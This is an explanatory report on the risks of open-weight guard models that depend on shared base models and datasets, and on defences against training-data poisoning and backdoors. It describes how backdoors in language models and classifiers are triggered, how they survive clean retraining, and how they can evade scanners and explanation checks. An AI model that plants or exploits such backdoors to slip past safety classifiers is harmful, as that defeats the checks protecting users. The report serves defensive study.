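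In its reinforcement learning experiment, the Qwen team sensibly kept Qwen3Guard out of the final grading and used WildGuard and Qwen3-235B as judges instead. WildGuard was fairly independent, since it came from a different developer and was built on a different base model. Qwen3-235B was less independent because a version of it had helped to label Qwen3Guard's training data. But it graded more harshly than WildGuard, so this connection doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

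### How concentrated is the dependence?

Download counts are a poor measure of real use. The *llama-guard3* page on Ollama, a site for running models locally, once listed 30,600 downloads of Llama Guard 3. A single download could be used for a student's experiment or to protect a service with millions of users. Cloudflare's customers use the model without downloading it.

Integrations are better evidence of who relies on a classifier. Llama Guard 3 is part of products from Cloudflare and Snowflake, appears in Microsoft's catalogue and is one of the judges in RAG-Safety-Bench. A fault in it could affect otherwise unconnected customers, buyers and researchers. But a catalogue entry shows only that a model is available. Even for the products, outsiders don't know how many messages the model checks, how many customers have switched it on, or whether those customers block flagged messages or just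 log them.

Comparing the base models behind different guard models is another way to look for shared weaknesses. *ReasoningShield* (2025) and *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) identify the base models of several guard models, and two NVIDIA pages, *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-content-safety* and *Nemotron-3-Content-Safety*, do so for two more.

| Base model family | Guard models |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | Llama Guard 1 to 4, Aegis-Guard, Nemotron Safety Guard V2, JailJudge Guard |
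| Mistral 7B | WildGuard, MD-Judge |
| Google's Gemma | ShieldGemma, Nemotron 3 Content Safety, the guard that filtered data for Nemotron 3 Nano |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Qwen3Guard |

The Llama group in the table is less uniform than it looks. Meta built the first Llama Guard from Llama 2 and Llama Guard 4 from a cut-down Llama 4 Scout, so a flaw in one base model need not exist in the other. Aegis-Guard is much more closely tied to the first Llama Guard, because NVIDIA made it by adding a small trained component to that model. Aegis-Guard could therefore have inherited any fault that Meta's safety training put into Llama Guard's weights.

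Guard models in different rows can also be less independent than they look, because developers reuse each other's datasets. NVIDIA built its newer guard on Gemma instead of Llama but kept the taxonomy of Aegis 2.0. Changing the base model would remove a flaw that came from Llama, but it would not add a harm that the taxonomy leaves out.

The public evidence therefore shows only that the same few guard models and corpora appear in many unrelated places, and Llama Guard 3 is the clearest case. Nobody outside the companies can say what share of the world's chatbot traffic depends on any of them.

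### What limits the spread of a fault

A guard model is rarely the only protection. Most chatbots also have their own safety training, although Liao points out that its strictness varies between providers. Cloudflare's customers can combine Llama Guard with rate limits and tools that detect automated traffic.

Several classifiers can also check the same content. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content, then has a slower reasoning model review it. ROOST likewise recommends pairing fast classifiers with slower ones. The reasoning model can correct the small classifiers' false alarms, but it never receives the content they miss, so they need very high recall. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some launches.

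A majority vote among guard models can reduce both missed harmful messages and false alarms if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each miss 10% of harmful messages and flag 4% of harmless ones, and a message counts as harmful when at least two flag it. If their errors are independent, the group misses 2.8% of harmful messages and flags about 0.5% of harmless ones. If all three learned the same errors from the same corpus, the rates stay at 10% and 4%.

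Chen, Cai and Zhang tested this idea in *HeteroGuard* with all 20 possible groups of three judges drawn from six models. On several of the chatbot families they tested, mixed groups had better precision and fewer false alarms than repeated votes by the same model. They recommend the method for deciding which replies need a closer look, not as a complete safeguard. Their result supports mixing models but doesn't show how well a mixed group would resist a fault in shared training data.

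Companies can also retrain an open-weight classifier on their own examples. Retraining could correct inherited mistakes that their labels cover, but it might not remove a backdoor, since the backdoors Hu and colleagues planted survived later training on clean data. Customers of a hosted service can retrain only if the host allows it.

Bluesky is among the organisations that use Coop for moderation, according to Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*. Human reviewers can catch errors that several models share, but if they see only flagged content, they will find only false alarms. To find harms that the classifier missed, a company also has to send them user reports and a sample of the messages it passed.

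## What can developers and users check before they trust one?

Dataset builders can check the most, because they see every record and know who supplied it. A company that downloads a guard model usually has only the weights and a model card, so it has to judge the training data from how the model behaves. Mistakes also become harder to undo after release, because copies keep circulating. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution. Each round gives someone a chance to introduce a backdoor and makes it harder to establish who was responsible.

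### Keeping a history of every record

For each record, a dataset builder can store the source dataset and its version, the person or model that wrote the text, whoever labelled it, the original label and every later change. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends keeping this history in a signed, append-only ledger, where old entries can't be changed or deleted. Anyone who revises a record signs the revision, which is added as a new entry. A guard model's developer could then trace a translated prompt back to its English original and, after finding one wrong label, find its copies.

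In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that auditors shouldn't count on seeing poisoned data, because an attacker with access could delete the altered examples after training. An append-only ledger would keep those examples. It wouldn't stop an insider from adding a false label and signing it, though the signature would identify the insider afterwards. To prevent this, a builder can limit who may edit the data and require a second person to approve each edit, as many software teams do with code.

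Some image datasets are lists of web links, and the image at a link can change after the builder has checked it. The NSA guidance warns that someone could buy expired web addresses on such a list and replace the images, in one case for as little as $60. With little effort, the builder can publish a hash of every image so that people who download the images can discard any that no longer match. Builders should also check the images against hashes of known abuse images before release.

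The guidance recommends adding clean data so that poisoned examples are outnumbered and the model "forgets" them, but this advice looks weaker now than it did in May 2025. Souly and colleagues found later that year that the amount of clean data made little difference to a backdoor, although extra data may still dilute more general damage. The guidance also treats abrupt changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and gradual ones as ordinary drift, though a well-hidden backdoor would normally cause neither.

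### How many records must a reviewer read?

Suppose a share p of the records is faulty and a reviewer reads n of them at random. The chance that any one record is sound is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty record, that number has to fall to 0.05, which gives:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

| Share of faulty records | Records to read | Time at 30 seconds each |
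|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 250 hours |

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who notices only half of them has to read about twice as many records, and the NSA guidance warns that subtle edits can look valid to people. Honest mistakes also make tampering harder to detect, because a reviewer can find many of them without learning whether someone planted others.

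Knowing who supplied each record can greatly reduce the number a reviewer has to read. Suppose a corpus of a million records contains 100 planted ones, all from a contributor who supplied 1,000 records. A tenth of that contributor's records are planted, so a reviewer who samples only from that contributor needs to read 29 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one planted record, compared with about 30,000 when sampling from the whole corpus.

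This works only if the reviewer has some reason to suspect that contributor. With 1,000 contributors who each supplied the same number of records, reading 29 from each comes to 29,000, which saves almost no reading. A builder therefore has to decide which sources to trust less, such as anonymous uploads or a new labelling contractor, and read more of their work. Keeping track of who supplied each record also helps after a bad one is found, because the builder can withdraw that contributor's other 999 records at once instead of searching a million for the remaining 99.

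### Cleaning the data before training

A model developer who uses other people's datasets can verify the hashes and signatures when the data arrives and again before each training run. If a check fails, the NSA guidance recommends stopping the run and auditing the whole database. These checks catch changes made after the builder signed the data, but not faults that were already there.

The developer can look for those by having people, or a model unrelated to the original labeller, relabel a sample without seeing the old labels. Statistical audits can also flag labels that don't fit the content. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tested such audits on images, against an attacker who had planted a backdoor by changing only the labels. Without an audit, the backdoor worked on at least 94% of test images. After an audit removed suspicious examples, it worked on 0.2% for one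 pair of image classes but on about 24% for three other pairs.

The experiment also tested whether switching to an audit that the attacker hadn't prepared for would help the defender. Each audit removed 5% of the data. The backdoor worked 15.8% of the time after the switch and 13.8% without it, so switching didn't help. Text may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to rely on keeping the audit's choice of statistic secret.

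In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every training example before another model learned from it. The rewriting model also saw similar harmless examples, which steered it toward harmless text. They tested this on four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, against five types of backdoor that make a chatbot answer harmful requests.

- The average success rate of the backdoors fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting with the same instructions but without the harmless examples left it at 40.2%, and four defences that work during or after training left it between 49.0% and 71.5%.
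- In one timed test, rewriting, training and running the model took 6.5 minutes instead of 4.7. In a separate test, rewriting did not lower the models' average scores on seven general benchmarks.
- Rewriting also helped against poisoning without a hidden signal. The poisoned models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests, and with 26% to 35% after rewriting. Both Llama models had complied with less than 3% before the attack, so the defence left a lot of damage.

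Halloran and Bhatt did not test the method on classifiers, and it is poorly suited to guard-model data. A guard model must be trained on harmful examples, but the rewriting model is meant to make them harmless. If it turned a request for weapon instructions into a polite question about safety and the label stayed "unsafe", the classifier would learn to block polite questions about safety. Rewriting the text also doesn't correct false labels. A developer could ask for paraphrases that keep the meaning, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how well this removes backdoors from a guard model's data.

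### Comparing one version with the next

A developer should also keep a private test set, written by people who did not build the training data. Górski and colleagues found that they had trained on nearly all of PL-Guard's ordinary items, which shows how easily a public test can end up in training data.

A developer can also use the same private test to see what changed between versions, by comparing individual verdicts as well as averages. Suppose the old and new versions of a classifier each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts, so both have 90% recall. If the old version caught 40 of the prompts that the new one misses, and 35 of those 40 concern forged prescriptions, there is probably something wrong with the new training data on that subject. The developer can then look up which records on the subject are new and who supplied them. This comparison wouldn't reveal a backdoor unless the test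 happened to contain its signal.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that checks models for backdoors (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out possible triggers and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers. It needs the model's files, but no training data and no prior knowledge of the backdoor.

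The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including 45 that the team had poisoned itself. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced one fixed response, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same formula as for spot checks. That would be far too high for a hosting site that scanned thousands of models.

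The scanner works best when a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. The paper does not cover signals that depend on context. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the signal, which would make the signal harder to find, according to the paper. Microsoft says it has not tried the scanner on models that handle images, such as Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron 3.5. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

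*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by a topic and a tone instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. This suggests that models leak this kind of backdoor much less than they leak fixed-phrase ones. The experiment used plain sampling instead of Microsoft's complete method, so it doesn't prove that the scanner would fail.

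The scanner was not tested on any guard models, and it would probably need changes to work on one. It measures how much a possible signal alters a model's answers to simple, harmless questions. A guard model would label those questions "safe" anyway, so a backdoor that turns "unsafe" into "safe" would not change its answers. The scanner would have to use harmful questions instead.

#### When the auditor knows what to look for

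Hughes and colleagues trained several hundred backdoored models and assumed that the auditor had the weights and knew what the attacker wanted, but couldn't see the training data. Trying single words and word fragments often found the planted signal, but also turned up many others that worked just as well, because poisoning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. Two methods that search for an effective input never recovered the planted signal. The best method recovered it 42% of the time.

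They think it is easy to tell that something is odd about such models but hard to identify what it is. They also consider their own backdoors crude, so a careful attacker's backdoors would probably be harder to find. Guard models may be slightly easier to audit in one respect, because an attacker has fewer possible aims. The auditor can look for signals that make harmful content pass or harmless content fail, without having to imagine everything a chatbot could do wrong.

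#### Checking a classifier's reasons

Some guard models explain their verdicts, which lets users check the verdict on each message as it arrives. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, measured how closely a classifier's stated reason matches the wording of the message. If a hidden signal determined the verdict, the reason often has little to do with the rest of the text. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on five tasks, including toxicity detection, with backdoors that worked at least 98.7% of the time.

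On toxicity, the check let through only 1.3% to 1.9% of the attacks. Across all five tasks, it wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of ordinary messages. Liu and Zou then poisoned a news-topic classifier so that it also gave plausible reasons. A more elaborate version of the check, set to flag 10% of ordinary messages, still let through 46% to 63% of these attacks, which they conclude is too many for automatic blocking. The check also doesn't work on classifiers such as Llama Guard, which return only a verdict and category codes.

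### Verifying the files

Adopters can at least confirm that they have the files the developer released. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for signing models of any size and format, which a group from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer launched in April 2025 as part of an Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) project. The developer signs the files after training, and users verify the signature before they load them. According to OpenSSF, NVIDIA's model catalogue supports the resulting standard, and Google's Kaggle has tested a version that signs models automatically when developers upload them.

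A signature is more useful than a hash on a download page, because an intruder who replaced the files could replace the hash too. But users have to check who signed, since anyone can put their own valid signature on an altered copy. IBM gives the exact identity that should appear on its signed Granite models. The same check would solve the problem of unofficial copies of Llama Guard 4 if Meta signed the original.

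A valid signature doesn't show that a model is sound, because a developer can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data. Microsoft also warns that attackers can hide ordinary malware in model files, so that just loading a model runs their code. Adopters should therefore scan the files for malware too.

### Testing on one's own messages

Benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a guard model will work in a particular product. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open guard models on 13 public datasets. Average accuracy was 58% for Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, 68% for Qwen3Guard 8B and 69% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. These results are somewhat unfair to the models, because several of the datasets contain instructions hidden in documents, which a general content classifier may not be built to catch. But anyone who wants that protection would need to check whether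 a model provides it before relying on it.

A company can draw a random sample of its own messages and have people label them under its own policy before seeing the classifier's verdicts. If the classifier flags none of 299 harmless messages, the company can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1%. Recall takes much more work to measure, because harmful messages are rare. If they make up 1% of traffic, people have to label about 10,000 messages to find 100 harmful ones. If the classifier catches 90 of those, its true recall is probably between 83% and 94%.

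User reports and posts that moderators removed are an easier source of harmful examples, but they overrepresent harms people already notice. The company should choose its threshold on one part of the sample and measure performance on another, with enough messages in each language its customers use. It should also keep the test so that it can compare replacements quickly if a host retires the model at short notice, as Groq did.

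Faulkner and colleagues gave a second model labelled examples from other datasets, then had it estimate whether each of a classifier's verdicts was right. For Granite Guardian, these estimates were right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for trusting every verdict. For Qwen3Guard, the best gain was 11 percentage points, with an improvement on only 6 of the 13 datasets. The gain was at most about 3 points when the second model was given a scrambled fingerprint instead of the text, so the method helps little where privacy rules are strictest, such as at companies that have promised not to read their customers' messages.

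### Combining classifiers with different ancestry

The NSA guidance also recommends combining several distinct models. For guard models, "distinct" should mean that each has a different base model, training data and labeller. That rules out pairs such as WildGuard and GLiGuard, which share a training set.

A second classifier is useful even if it never blocks anything. A company can run it on a sample of traffic and have people read the messages on which the two classifiers disagree. If the main classifier keeps passing one kind of message that the second one flags, the company has found a blind spot, whether an attacker or a labelling mistake caused it. A company with a small budget would probably learn more from this comparison than from scanning the weights.

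### Does any guard model follow the official guidance?

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, a structured list of everything that went into a system (G7, 2026). According to CyberMaterial's *CISA Releases AI SBOM Guidance*, the list should cover models, datasets, software, providers, licences and dependencies.

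The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help organisations meet some duties under the EU's AI Act. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 document calls a bill of materials "not sufficient" for security and recommends connecting it to tools that track known vulnerabilities. To do the same for training data, someone would first have to maintain a public list of datasets with known faults.

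No open-weight guard model appears to come with a bill of materials that follows the G7 guidance or with a signed history of its training data. This isn't surprising, since the guidance is less than seven months old. NVIDIA and HiveTraceLab already publish some of the recommended information, but not enough for a complete bill of materials.

Model signing is further along, though it is unclear whether this is true for guard models. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* states that the company's Granite language models are signed, but it mentions the Guardian models separately and doesn't state whether they are signed too. NVIDIA marks signed models in its catalogue, so customers can check whether the guard model they plan to use is signed.

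The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. This is a weak assurance because it covers only known compromises, so a developer who had never checked for any could sign it honestly. A buyer would learn more by asking which checks the developer ran, on how many records, and with what results.
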